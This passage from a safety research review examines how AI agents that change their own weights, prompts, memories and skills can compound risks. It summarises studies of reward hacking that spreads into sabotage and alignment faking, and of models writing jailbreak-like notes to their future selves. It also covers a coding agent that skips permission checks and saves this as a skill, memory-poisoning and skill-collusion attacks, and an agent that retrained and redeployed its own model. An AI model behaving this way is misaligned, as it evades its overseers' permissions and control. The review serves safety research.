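As a remedy, Yu and colleagues propose *on-policy correction*, which means training the model on its own runs with only the mistakes repaired. A separate agent finds the step where a failed run went wrong, and the expert rewrites only that step. Training on about 500 examples, most of them corrected in this way, kept planning failures rare and gave an average success rate of 79.7%. This is 1.7 points above the untrained model in the same scaffold. That gain is small enough to be chance, but the method more clearly avoided the 15-point loss.

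A scaffold evolved around one model can still work well with another. Gemini's average rose from 84.4% to 93.6% in the scaffold built for Qwen, although it did slightly worse on budget approvals. A stronger model can apparently adapt to instructions written for a weaker one, whereas light training of the weaker model can remove the behaviour those instructions rely on.

### Weights and scaffold that drift apart

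The same problem can develop gradually as an agent keeps changing. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it *brain-body mismatch*, meaning that the scaffold requires behaviour the model has not learned, or prevents the model from using abilities it has. In their simplest example, the model writes tool calls in one format but the evolved scaffold uses another, so it rejects calls that are otherwise correct.

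The CoEvo-RSI paper measures the visible part of the mismatch between model and scaffold with a mismatch rate, the share of the model's turns that contain a malformed output, a call to a nonexistent tool or another breach of the scaffold's rules. The CoEvo-RSI system keeps an archive of old scaffolds and weights. When a new scaffold appears, the system looks for the saved weights that work best with it, or merges several sets of weights, before training further.

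In one test, Qwen3.5-9B read records of failed runs by teams of agents and had to name the agent and the step responsible. The full system's mismatch rate never exceeded 0.22% over ten rounds. When only the scaffold evolved, the rate was above 1% in eight rounds. When only the weights changed, it stayed near zero, but the agent found the right step at most 35% of the time. A low mismatch rate therefore does not mean an agent is good at its task, and Su and colleagues do not present it as a full measure of fit. A version that always built on the latest weights and scaffold got worse in round 4 and finished with the lowest step accuracy of any version.

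In a second experiment, Su and colleagues found that a set of weights can fit one scaffold much better than others. They paired the scaffold from each of ten rounds with every saved set of weights and rescaled the mismatch rates from 0 for the best pair to 1 for the worst. The weights from round 3 scored between 0.54 and 1.00 with the scaffolds from rounds 4 to 9, but 0.02 with the scaffold from round 10. That last pair performed best in the run, and newer weights fitted the round 10 scaffold less well. Restoring old weights may therefore not undo a change, because it creates a new combination with the current scaffold, which may behave unlike any tested version.

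### What this means for capability tests

Safety testers often measure what an agent can do to learn how much harm it could cause. If the gains from two changes compound, testing each change alone can understate what an agent with both can do. In the mathematics experiment, one would predict a score of 15.8% from the separate tests, but the agent with both changes scored 24.8%. A similar gap in a skill such as finding software vulnerabilities could take an agent past a danger threshold that neither change reached alone.

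That last step is an inference. None of these experiments was designed to measure a dangerous skill, and most of the agents used small models. Predictions from the separate results are also sometimes too high and sometimes too low. For the agent that Yu and colleagues trained by imitation, the separate results predict 84.3%, but the joint agent scored 63.1%.

A higher joint score may also overstate real ability. In *SIA*, training and scaffold search both optimize against the same scoring program, each without information about what the other has exploited. The paper warns that they could reach a combination that scores well but fails after a small change to either part, though it does not measure this. In *HarnessX*, a scaffold edit alone raised an agent's score from 74.8% to 79.6%, partly because some answers exploited the format that the scorer expected.

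There is even less evidence about whether safety losses add up. *SIA*, *Co-Harness* and *VACE* measured only task performance, as did Kim and colleagues and Yu and colleagues. *HarnessX* tests whether a customer-service agent obeys company policy, but only with fixed weights. In the telecom version, each edit added another reminder to the agent's instructions. The sixth conflicted with earlier ones, and compliance fell from 94.7% to 80.7%.

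Su and colleagues came closest to measuring safety after a joint change. Their database agent had to write a query if the user's role allowed access to every table and column involved, and refuse otherwise. The original Qwen3.5-9B broke the access rules in 5.7% of cases on one benchmark and 12.6% on another that was kept out of training. The co-evolved agent broke them in 1.6% and 5.7%. It also answered more requests correctly on both, so the improvement did not come only from refusing more often. As with SafeEvolve, safe behaviour was part of the score the agent was improving. Su and colleagues did not report violation rates for an agent with only the new weights or only the new scaffold, so the interaction effect on safety remains unknown.

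## Whether safety effects add up, amplify or cancel

A few experiments have varied two factors that affect safety and tested the combinations. Researchers made all the changes, so the results, like those from the office tasks that Ying and colleagues used, don't show how often an agent would combine such changes itself. Most of the experiments vary a prompt, which is one of the easiest things for an agent to rewrite.

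### Two security prompts that do worse together

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, studied models that read incoming email and decide whether to block it. The benchmark contained 1,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 phishing emails, which try to trick people into handing over passwords or access. The main study covered 11 models and ten prompting strategies, but it did not separate the effect of the system prompt (the standing instructions) from that of the user prompt (which comes with each email).

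Litvak therefore ran a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the factors, on two Google Gemini models. Each prompt was either neutral or focused on security. The table gives recall, the share of phishing emails that the model blocked.

| Model | No security wording | In the user prompt only | In the system prompt only | In both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.8% | 67.4% | 98.5% | 85.7% |
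| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.1% | 71.1% | 97.8% | 93.1% |

On Gemini 3 Flash, security wording added 14.6 points when it was only in the user prompt and 45.7 when it was only in the system prompt. The interaction effect is

85.7 − 67.4 − 98.5 + 52.8 = −27.4 points.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash it is −30.7 points.

The interaction is negative partly because the detection rate can't exceed 100%. Adding the two separate gains to Gemini 3 Flash's starting rate predicts 113.1%, so the interaction effect had to be at least 13.1 points below zero. But this limit can't explain why the model did worse with both security prompts than with the security-oriented system prompt alone. Out of 1,000 phishing emails, it would miss 143 with both and 15 with only the system prompt. The security-oriented user prompt did improve detection when the system prompt was neutral.

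This reversal makes the average effect misleading. Litvak reports that security wording in the user prompt raised recall on Gemini 3 Flash by an average of 0.9 points, but this combines a gain of 14.6 points with a loss of 12.8.

It is unclear whether the agent with both prompts was less safe, because Litvak gives no false-alarm rates for the four combinations. High recall isn't enough, since a useless model that blocks every email would have perfect recall. In the main study, the most cautious strategy missed only 7% of phishing emails but blocked 57% of legitimate ones, averaged over the 11 models. The second security prompt may have made Gemini more discriminating even though recall fell. The experiment doesn't test why recall fell, and it covers only two models from one family.

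Prompts also interacted with the choice of model. GPT-4o-mini caught an average of 32.8% of phishing emails under six general strategies, and 93.7% under instructions to prioritise one signal. The same kind of change lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's catch rate from 94.6% to 75.4%, though Haiku had been overcautious under the general strategies, blocking 81% of legitimate email. Litvak suggests that narrow instructions lead a strong detector to drop its broader reasoning in favour of the named signal, but give a weak one a signal it wasn't using. If so, a prompt edit that helps an agent with its current weights could hurt it after the weights improve.

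### One scaffold, six models

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether safety scores measured on a bare model still hold inside a scaffold. Six models (Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. The second has another copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third, map-reduce, splits the question into parts, answers them in separate calls and combines the results.

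The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Across 60,112 scored answers, the share of safe answers was 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce.

These averages hide large differences between models. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the pooled score by only 0.4 points:

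| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | With map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Suppose a developer running Llama 4 directly considers switching to Opus and adding the map-reduce scaffold. The switch alone adds 38.0 points and the scaffold alone adds 18.8, so if the effects were additive, making both changes would give 67.8%. The actual figure is 32.2%, an interaction effect of −35.6 points. Replacing one company's model with another's is a far bigger change than a round of self-training, so this result shows that changing the weights can alter a scaffold's effect, but not how much a typical update would alter it.

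Map-reduce lowered scores partly because it changed the questions the workers were answering. Most of the test questions were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it divided a question among its workers. Gringras restored the options in a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4.

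In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, both directly and through a scaffold of three workers that each received the whole question. In multiple-choice form, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct with either method. In open-ended form, the count was 843 directly and 837 through the scaffold. The interaction effect is about half a percentage point, as close to additive as any result in these studies. The result is not very informative, though, because the scaffold had almost no effect in either format, so there was little to amplify or cancel.

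Format and model interacted on the sycophancy questions. Moving from multiple choice to open-ended answers raised Opus's score from 42.1% to 75.0% but GPT-5.2's only from 57.1% to 60.0%, so which model looks safer depends on the format. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. On the bias questions, the effects of model and format nearly added up, with four of the five models gaining between 3.3 and 4.2 points from the open-ended format. Those scores were already above 90%, which left little room for the gains to differ.

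Gringras also found that more safety instruction could lower a safety score. When a chain of calls included strong warnings about bias, all six models did worse on the bias benchmark than without the chain, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models became more likely to say that a question could not be answered, even when the passage contained the answer. A chain with the same number of calls but only minimal instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so the wording caused most of the drop.

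### When the prompt in use matches the prompt in training

Prompts can also interact with training. Early evidence comes from Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat on grade-school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety, and varied the prompt template, the fixed text around each question. One template included a safety prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and safe. They then sent the model 400 harmful requests, with or without the safety prompt, and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests it complied with.

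| | Used without safety prompt | Used with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before mathematics training | 2.75% | 0.00% |
| Trained without safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| Trained with safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

Adding the safety prompt only in training or only in use lowered the attack success rate compared with leaving it out of both. Adding it in both raised the rate to 18.08%, the highest of the four. The interaction effect is 18.08 − 6.83 − 1.08 + 11.00 = 21.2 points, and no rate is near a limit that could have produced it. The same calculation gives 19.9 and 19.0 points for the two other safety templates Lyu and colleagues tried.

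Their explanation is that the model picks up some willingness to follow harmful instructions from harmless training data, and that this willingness comes out most when a request has the same format as the training examples. They recommend training without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards. This lowered mathematics accuracy by about 3 points compared with keeping the same template throughout.

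An agent that trains on records of its own work may well do the opposite. If the records include its standing prompt, and the prompt stays in place after training, the agent is in the bottom right-hand cell of the table. This is an inference from older models that researchers trained, and none of these studies tested it on an agent that trains itself.

A later experiment shows how strongly a prompt can bring out the effects of earlier training. It concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck.

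A version of GPT-4o with further training gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked it to format each answer as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with that system prompt, so at least 21.9 of the 22.3 points come from the interaction between the training and the prompt.

Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair a GPT-4o model trained only on insecure code. After training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the share of misaligned answers was near zero on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt. Further training can apparently shrink the interaction greatly, though here it did not quite remove it.

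### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Developers can make use of this dependence on context. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added instructions to the training prompts that explicitly asked for the unwanted behaviour, and removed them when the model was in use. For example, if the training data contained code that passed the given tests but failed on other inputs, the prompt asked for such code. The model then learned to write it on request rather than generally.

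In four settings, the method reduced the learning of unwanted behaviour without much loss of wanted skills. Prompts that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training also gave more protection. Anthropic describes this relationship as noisy in its post about the work, and adds that longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

The method became important because of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task. Anthropic's study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examined whether this behavior spreads. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the Anthropic study's design. Anthropic's researchers taught models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or by training them on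 synthetic documents, such as invented articles. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked.

The models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their developers' aims. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents cheating as acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated, but the cheating did not lead to the other misbehavior.

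Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this effect with Llama-3.3-70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, including whether the model uses blackmail to stop a monitoring system and whether it frames a colleague for misconduct. Five models that learned to cheat under ordinary prompts scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models whose training prompt called cheating acceptable also learned to cheat, but scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

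Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained the smaller OLMo 7B with six different inoculation prompts and found no clear benefit. Inoculated models showed the highest misalignment on two of their tests. However, they ran each prompt only once, and their models showed little consistent misalignment for a prompt to prevent.

Results for cheating itself are also mixed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a smaller Qwen model trained on programming problems kept cheating at average rates of 23% to 45%, depending on the condition. It also lost most of the accuracy that training would otherwise have added.

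The protection also depends on the prompt the model is given later. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography and shared an unusual format. When asked for its name in that format, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers. When the training included an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character, the model almost never made the claim without that prompt, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put it back. An instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back in some models. The training had apparently tied the behaviour more to the prompt's form than to its meaning.

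Training a model on its own answers reduced the problem in a different test. GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions incorrectly under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. With that prompt restored, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. This is mildly encouraging for agents that learn from their own work, although the advantage did not hold for every model.

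The newest attempted remedy replaces the English prompt with an invented word. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) added a new token (a unit of text) to a model's vocabulary, used it as the training prompt, and removed it before the model went into use. In their main comparisons, typing the English prompt made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned in models trained with an improved version of ordinary inoculation, and at most 8% in models trained with the new method. But the new method failed on flattery and harassment, and Africa and Holmes conclude that it hides the harmful behaviour instead of deleting it.

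This matters in practice because, as they note, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An agent that rewrites its own prompt might accidentally reproduce something like the training prompt. These experiments show that such wording can undo the protection, but they don't measure how likely an agent is to write it.

### Documents instead of prompts

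An inoculation prompt works only if somebody controls the later training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to supply the same message in advance, by training their model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described hacking favourably, even in debate, and the training looked protective in every test of the model's stated opinions. But after the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55.

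Some of that excess was there before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone had raised its score on the monitoring test. But the gap remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out, and the documents alone had caused much less misalignment on the other tests. This suggests an interaction, though they studied only one model and one set of tasks.

A second set of documents, which linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, gave a clearer result. Neither training on the documents nor learning to reward hack had much effect on the model's moral reasoning by itself. After both, the model gave reasons based on consequences much more often. Jose and Stastny think documents can create a link between two traits more easily than they can break an existing one.

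Golechha and colleagues combined hints in the prompt with documents about cheating, partly because of a misconfiguration. OLMo 7B had a misalignment score of 4.0% with hints alone, 12.8% and 10.0% in two runs with documents alone, and 10.1% and 14.8% with both. With each pair of runs averaged, the effects would add up exactly if the model with neither had scored about 3%. This is only a rough check, because the hints-only model started from a different stage of training.

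### Sorting the results

Expressing each result as a rate of unsafe or wrong responses makes the results easier to compare, because a positive interaction effect is then always bad.

| Combination | Interaction effect | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format and full-question scaffold | +0.5 points | Additive |
| Insecure code in training and coding prompt in use | At least +21.9 points | Amplifying |
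| Security wording in system prompt and user prompt | +27.4 points | Benefits partly cancel |
| Safety prompt in training and in use | +21.2 points | Benefits cancel and reverse |
| Reward-hacking training and inoculation prompt | Negative if the prompt alone is harmless | Harm cancels |

Safety effects can also amplify when someone merges separately trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The merged adapters may make the model less safe even if each is harmless alone.

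Whether a combination of modifications amplifies a harm or cancels a safeguard, the resulting system is less safe than the sum of the separate results would suggest. Inoculation is the exception here, but its benefit can disappear when the prompt changes again.

Whether two changes count as adding up, amplifying or cancelling also depends on the starting point. In the Llama 2 experiment, suppose the original model is the one trained with the safety prompt and used without it, which has a rate of 6.83%. Adding the prompt in use makes it less safe (18.08%), and so does switching to the version trained without the prompt (11.00%), but making both changes lowers the rate to 1.08%. From this starting point, two harmful changes cancel out, although the same four numbers earlier showed two safeguards undermining each other. An agent that keeps modifying itself changes its starting point with every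 update, so a pair of changes that was once dangerous may later be protective, or the reverse.

None of the additive results involves two large safety effects measured in all four combinations (neither change, each alone, and both). This doesn't show that additivity is rare, because several of these researchers were looking for prompts that would bring bad behaviour back, and additive effects are less interesting to publish.

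## How an unsafe habit passes from memory into skills and weights

In the experiments on prompts and training, researchers made both changes. An agent that keeps learning can also turn one change into the next on its own. It may write a note about a task, build a skill from the note, and later train on the work it did with the skill. This carryover is the most concrete mechanism researchers have proposed for compounding.

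In an example from Gong and colleagues, two coding agents find that they can finish a repair by skipping a permission check. One agent uses this workaround and keeps no record of it. The other stores it as a skill, earns a high score for the repair, and uses the skill again in later workflows. A model trained on those workflows may learn the workaround too. The example is hypothetical, but each step resembles something that existing agents do.

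Chen, Feng and colleagues organise their October 2026 survey, which draws on 683 papers, around paths like this one. They follow a single piece of stored influence and examine what changes at each move. Sorting risks by component would put the note, the skill and the retrained model in separate categories, although they belong to one causal chain. The most relevant properties they compare are *persistence* (how long the influence lasts), *authority* (what it may affect) and *scope* (the range of tasks, users and agents it reaches). Authority rises as the influence goes from observation to evidence, task context, procedure and finally action. All three properties can grow even if the wording stays the same.

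### The workaround becomes a memory

The workaround lasts only as long as the task unless the coding agent records it in a note, which makes it available in later sessions. The note should have little authority, since it shows only that a method once worked, and it should apply only to similar repairs. Deleting the note at this stage removes the habit, provided the agent has not yet copied it anywhere.

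However, notes often gain authority as the agent writes them, and this does not require an attacker. The survey describes AuthMem-Bench, which uses pairs of histories that contain the same statement and lead to the same later task, but the statement's source permits using it for that task in only one of them. The benchmark tests whether this difference survives when the agent condenses each history into a memory. The difference can disappear even when the statement is preserved. Another test, PASB, covers ordinary user remarks. An agent may save a passing claim as an established fact, drop the record of who made it, or apply it more widely than the user meant.

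For the coding agent, the most dangerous error would be a note that the user had approved skipping the check, when the user had approved it only once, for a harmless file, or had never approved it. Gong and colleagues describe EAL-Bench, a benchmark in which false memories of authorisation can lead agents to take unauthorised actions. In the notes that Liang and colleagues studied, the agents had similarly turned permission to skip confirmation during one chore into a standing rule.

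Models have also written themselves instructions that nobody authorised. When a long task fills the space for text that a model can read at once, the model may write a summary and continue from that. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves*, reports that OpenAI found 27 summaries resembling jailbreaks (text meant to make a model ignore its rules) in one training run of an unreleased model. At least one of these instructions changed the model's later behaviour. The count is given without a rate, so we can't tell from it how often models do this. Because this happened during reinforcement learning, training could have strengthened the tendency to write such summaries if they helped the model score well, though this is an inference.

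One defence is to stop treating a memory of permission as permission. Chen, Feng and colleagues separate the right to store an item from the right to act on it, and describe several systems that check the right to act at the moment of use. One of them, CaMeL, works out from the user's request which steps the program may take, and prevents untrusted data from changing those steps. A related proposal deals with real permissions that have become outdated. It specifies which changes to the agent leave a permission valid, and sets a fixed limit on what the permission can ever allow. Under such a rule, a coding agent that has gained a new tool since the user approved a repair might have to ask again before making that repair.

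### The memory becomes a skill

When the agent turns its note about the workaround into a skill, a record of what it did becomes a procedure for it to follow. The agent may then use the workaround for any task that matches the skill's description, without reading the original note, so deleting the note no longer helps.

Checking the note before the conversion may not help either. In one study the survey describes, a filter approved text fragments because none contained a complete malicious instruction, and the summariser then joined them into a complete instruction. The skill therefore needs its own check, even after a careful check of its source.

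In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues tested how an agent's unsafe success becomes a skill. In their example, a user asks the coding agent Claude Code for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically at certain points when programmers save or share code. The user wants the hook to send local settings files to a team address, and asks the agent to save this as the standard convention. Many tasks later, in a new session, a user asks only for the standard hooks in a fresh copy of a project. The agent follows its saved skill and writes a hook that sends a settings file to that outside address. Without the skill, it handles the same request safely.

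The benchmark has 25 episodes of 21 tasks each, in blocks of three. Malicious blocks alternate with blocks of related harmless work, and the agent updates its skills after every block except the last, which is a new session of harmless tasks. The researchers erased the files, running programs and conversation between tasks and kept only the skill library, so a change in behaviour from one task to the next had to come through a skill. They ran four agents, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7, with each of five methods of learning skills, and also tested one agent with its built-in method, for a total of 21 combinations.

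An unsafe skill causes later harm only if the agent writes it, retrieves it and follows it. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there (14 according to a second AI judge). Agents without skill learning caused almost no harm. With the method EvoSkill, 25% to 31% of the new session's tasks ended in harm, depending on the agent. With SkillOpt, no tasks did, whichever agent used it, even though its skills in the agent OpenClaw had the worst average safety score of any method's. OpenClaw never retrieved the unsafe ones, so counting the dangerous skills in its library would have poorly predicted the harm they caused.

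Most of this effect depended on the malicious tasks. When the researchers replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, while the agents remained about equally useful. The experiment shows that an unsafe success can survive as a skill, but not how often this would happen in ordinary work. Half of the 18 tasks the agents learned from were malicious, a far larger share than most users would supply.

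In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, the average rate of harm rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine, so most of the increase came from the first three. The starting rate is much higher than the 1.5% average in the harmless control, so these two combinations may have been unusually vulnerable. Mixing malicious and harmless tasks in the same update changed the rate of harm by no more than 2.5 percentage points, and the unsafe step remained alongside the useful ones.

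When the malicious tasks came early, 40.7% of the harmless tasks during learning ended in harm, compared with 19.8% when they came late. The rate in the new session was similar either way. If an agent learns an unsafe skill late, its logs may therefore make the skill look less serious than it is, because the agent has had few chances to use it.

### The skill spreads through workflows

A workaround that saves time is likely to get used. Once the coding agent's workflows routinely call the skill, the model no longer has to judge in each case whether skipping the check is acceptable, which further increases the workaround's authority. The workaround also becomes more persistent, because workflow rules, shared documents and changed code can all outlast the skill. If other agents use the same files, its scope extends to them. By then, deleting the original memory does nothing, and deleting the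 skill stops new calls to it but leaves every copied instruction in place.

Several studies in the survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues cover parts of this spread. In MAPLE-Guard, a poisoned note in one agent's private memory moved into a shared memory and influenced agents that had never seen the attack. A monitor that read only the messages between agents could have missed it. In EVOMAL, agents writing new skills imitated planted malicious ones under different names, and the copies became templates for further copies. Removing the planted skills ended the problem immediately for two models, but another still reproduced the malicious pattern in 68% of tasks five rounds into the experiment.

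Skills can also be dangerous in combination. The survey describes ColluSkill, an attack that divides a harmful workflow among several installed skills, none of which contains the whole workflow. An agent's own skills could presumably combine in the same way by accident. One might skip a permission check on test systems, where skipping it is harmless, and another might run any repair on the live system.

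### The workflows become training data

When the model trains on records of these workflows, the workaround can enter its weights, and the agent can then use it without retrieving anything. The habit can affect any task given to any copy of the model, and it persists until somebody retrains the model or restores older weights. Deleting the memory, the skill and the workflow rules doesn't change the weights, and the model might even write the same note to memory again.

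Deletion can still help before training starts. MetaClaw, the agent that trains while its user is away, discards its old training records whenever its skill library changes. If its operator deleted an unsafe skill in time, this rule would presumably discard the records of work done with it. Removing only the records that openly mention the workaround would be less reliable. Gong and colleagues cite work on *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through generated data that does not visibly express it.

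Training can make the workaround more common than it was in the agent's work, because many systems train only on successful runs. Suppose the coding agent uses the workaround in 20% of its runs, and that these succeed 90% of the time, while runs that respect the permission check succeed 60% of the time. Out of 100 runs, 18 succeed with the workaround and 48 without it, so the workaround appears in 27% of the 66 successful runs.

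Gong and colleagues define a *selection-induced risk shift* as the average risk of the selected candidates minus the average risk of all candidates. They apply it to proposed updates, but the same calculation applies to training records, where the shift here is about 7 percentage points. If the retrained model uses the workaround as often as its training data did, and the success rates stay the same, the workaround's share rises to 36% after the second round of training, 46% after the third and 56% after the fourth.

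In this invented case, the skill and the training reinforce each other. Without the skill, the agent would never use the workaround, even after training on its successful runs. The rate of use would be 20% with the skill alone and 27% with the skill and one round of training. The interaction effect is therefore 7 percentage points after one round, and it grows to 36 after four. All of this growth occurs because the scoring rule ignores the permission check. If skipping the check counted as failure, no run that used the workaround would enter the training data.

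### An agent that retrained its own model

An agent may also start the training without being told to. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), by the AI security company Irregular, describes such a case. Irregular used a model with open weights, which anyone hosting the model can change. One copy of the model ran a coding agent, and another ran an application that the agent maintained. Both copies loaded the same saved weights.

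The application translated plain-language requests, such as adding a column that shows each rating minus 1.09, into "kelp", a query language the researchers had made up. The application scored 0% on test queries the researchers had held back. They told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, local tests, training tools and the weights, and it could deploy a new model.

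The agent traced the errors to the shared model, trained that model further, and replaced the old version. Both the application and future copies of the agent then ran on the new model.

Agents proposed training as the repair more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when the researchers provided a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or code repository suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. That limit may disappear as models improve, but operators can already withhold the training tools.

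Irregular also demonstrated two side effects. The new model could repeat sensitive information from its training after the source was no longer available, and retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model, so repairing one application also changed the safety of the coding agent, which nobody had asked to change. An operator could recover the refusal by restoring the old weights, but the application scored 0% with those weights.

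The setup favoured retraining because the language was fictional, the original model failed every test query, and the agent had everything it needed for an update. The experiment shows that an ordinary instruction can lead to a change in weights, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real maintenance work. The route also differs from the one in the permission example, because here the agent set out to repair the model. The coding agent with the workaround might never decide to train anything, but it could still pass the habit on if its operator trained a model on its records every night.

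Irregular points out that training a model and deploying one may each be legitimate engineering work, but together they produce a lasting change that nobody separately approved. It recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model and on how people evaluate and approve the result.

### Repairing what came from the memory

Chen, Feng and colleagues found that research has concentrated on what enters an agent's memory, what the agent retrieves and how to block a harmful action. They found little evidence on how to repair the skills, rules and models derived from a bad memory, or on what happens when a repaired agent starts learning again. They say this is difficult partly because a study can establish an attack by showing one successful path, but to establish a repair it must deal with every place where the influence could become active again. If the workaround has ten copies and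 an operator has an independent 90% chance of finding each, the chance of finding them all is about 35%.

An operator can search more effectively with a record of where each item came from. Gong and colleagues propose a graph that links each stored item to whatever the agent derived from it. Suppose the coding agent's note became one skill, two workflows used that skill, a model was trained on both workflows, and all four now show the habit. The note then has a *reach* of four and a *depth* of three, since the longest path runs from note to skill to workflow to model. The graph shows where the habit could have spread, but someone still has to test each item on it. Removing everything derived from the note would be safer but could also discard useful abilities.

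The best measurements of repair are for skills. Mao, Zhao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, which is unrelated to the SafeEvolve that trains weights and scaffold together. When the agent writes a skill, one model marks the unsafe passages and another deletes or narrows them without adding text. When the agent later uses the skill, the system counts harmful outcomes against it and eventually retires it. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also checks that the repaired skill still works on harmless tasks. The table gives results for 150 new-session tasks in OpenClaw, averaged over two methods of learning skills.

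| Protection | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm caused | Harmless task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing tool with fixed rules | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is that agents retrieved far fewer unsafe skills. Its advantage in preventing harm is small: harm occurred in six tasks with SafeEvolve, seven with SecureClaw and eight with SafeEvolve-UP. Agents with SecureClaw also completed more of the harmless work than those with either version of SafeEvolve. Controls that considered only usefulness achieved 13.3 points of SafeEvolve's 17.3-point reduction, so much of the benefit may come from removing skills from the library, whether or not they are screened for safety.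 None of these protections would correct a model that had already trained on work done with an unsafe skill, and the experiment did not train such a model.

### Which steps researchers have observed

Most of the individual steps now have direct evidence, but it comes from different systems:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model leaves an unauthorised instruction that affects its later work | Observed in an OpenAI training run |
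| An unsafe success becomes a skill that causes harm in a new session | Observed by Mao, Zhao and colleagues in 15 of 21 combinations |
| An unsafe skill becomes the template for another | Observed in EVOMAL, with large differences between models |
| A memory spreads from one agent to others | Observed in MAPLE-Guard |
| An agent retrains the model behind its own future copies | Observed by Irregular |
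| A model learns an unsafe habit from work done with an unsafe skill | Inferred from separate studies |

The first two steps are not quite connected, because the skills in *Practice Makes Unsafe* came directly from task records, without a separate memory in between. HarnessSafe, a benchmark described by Chen, Feng and colleagues, does include the conversion of memories into skills, along with shared files and handovers between agents. It follows an influence from storage to a visible violation, so it comes closest of these studies to a continuous trace through the scaffold.

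The step from skills to weights has the weakest evidence. MetaClaw trains on records of work done with its own skills, so a habit could pass this way, but the published example of this feedback concerns performance rather than safety. Other researchers have shown that models can learn to cheat from training that rewards cheating, and that self-training can weaken refusals even when the data look harmless. These findings make it plausible that the coding agent's model would learn the workaround. They don't show how strong the effect would be, or whether developers' training-data filters would prevent it.

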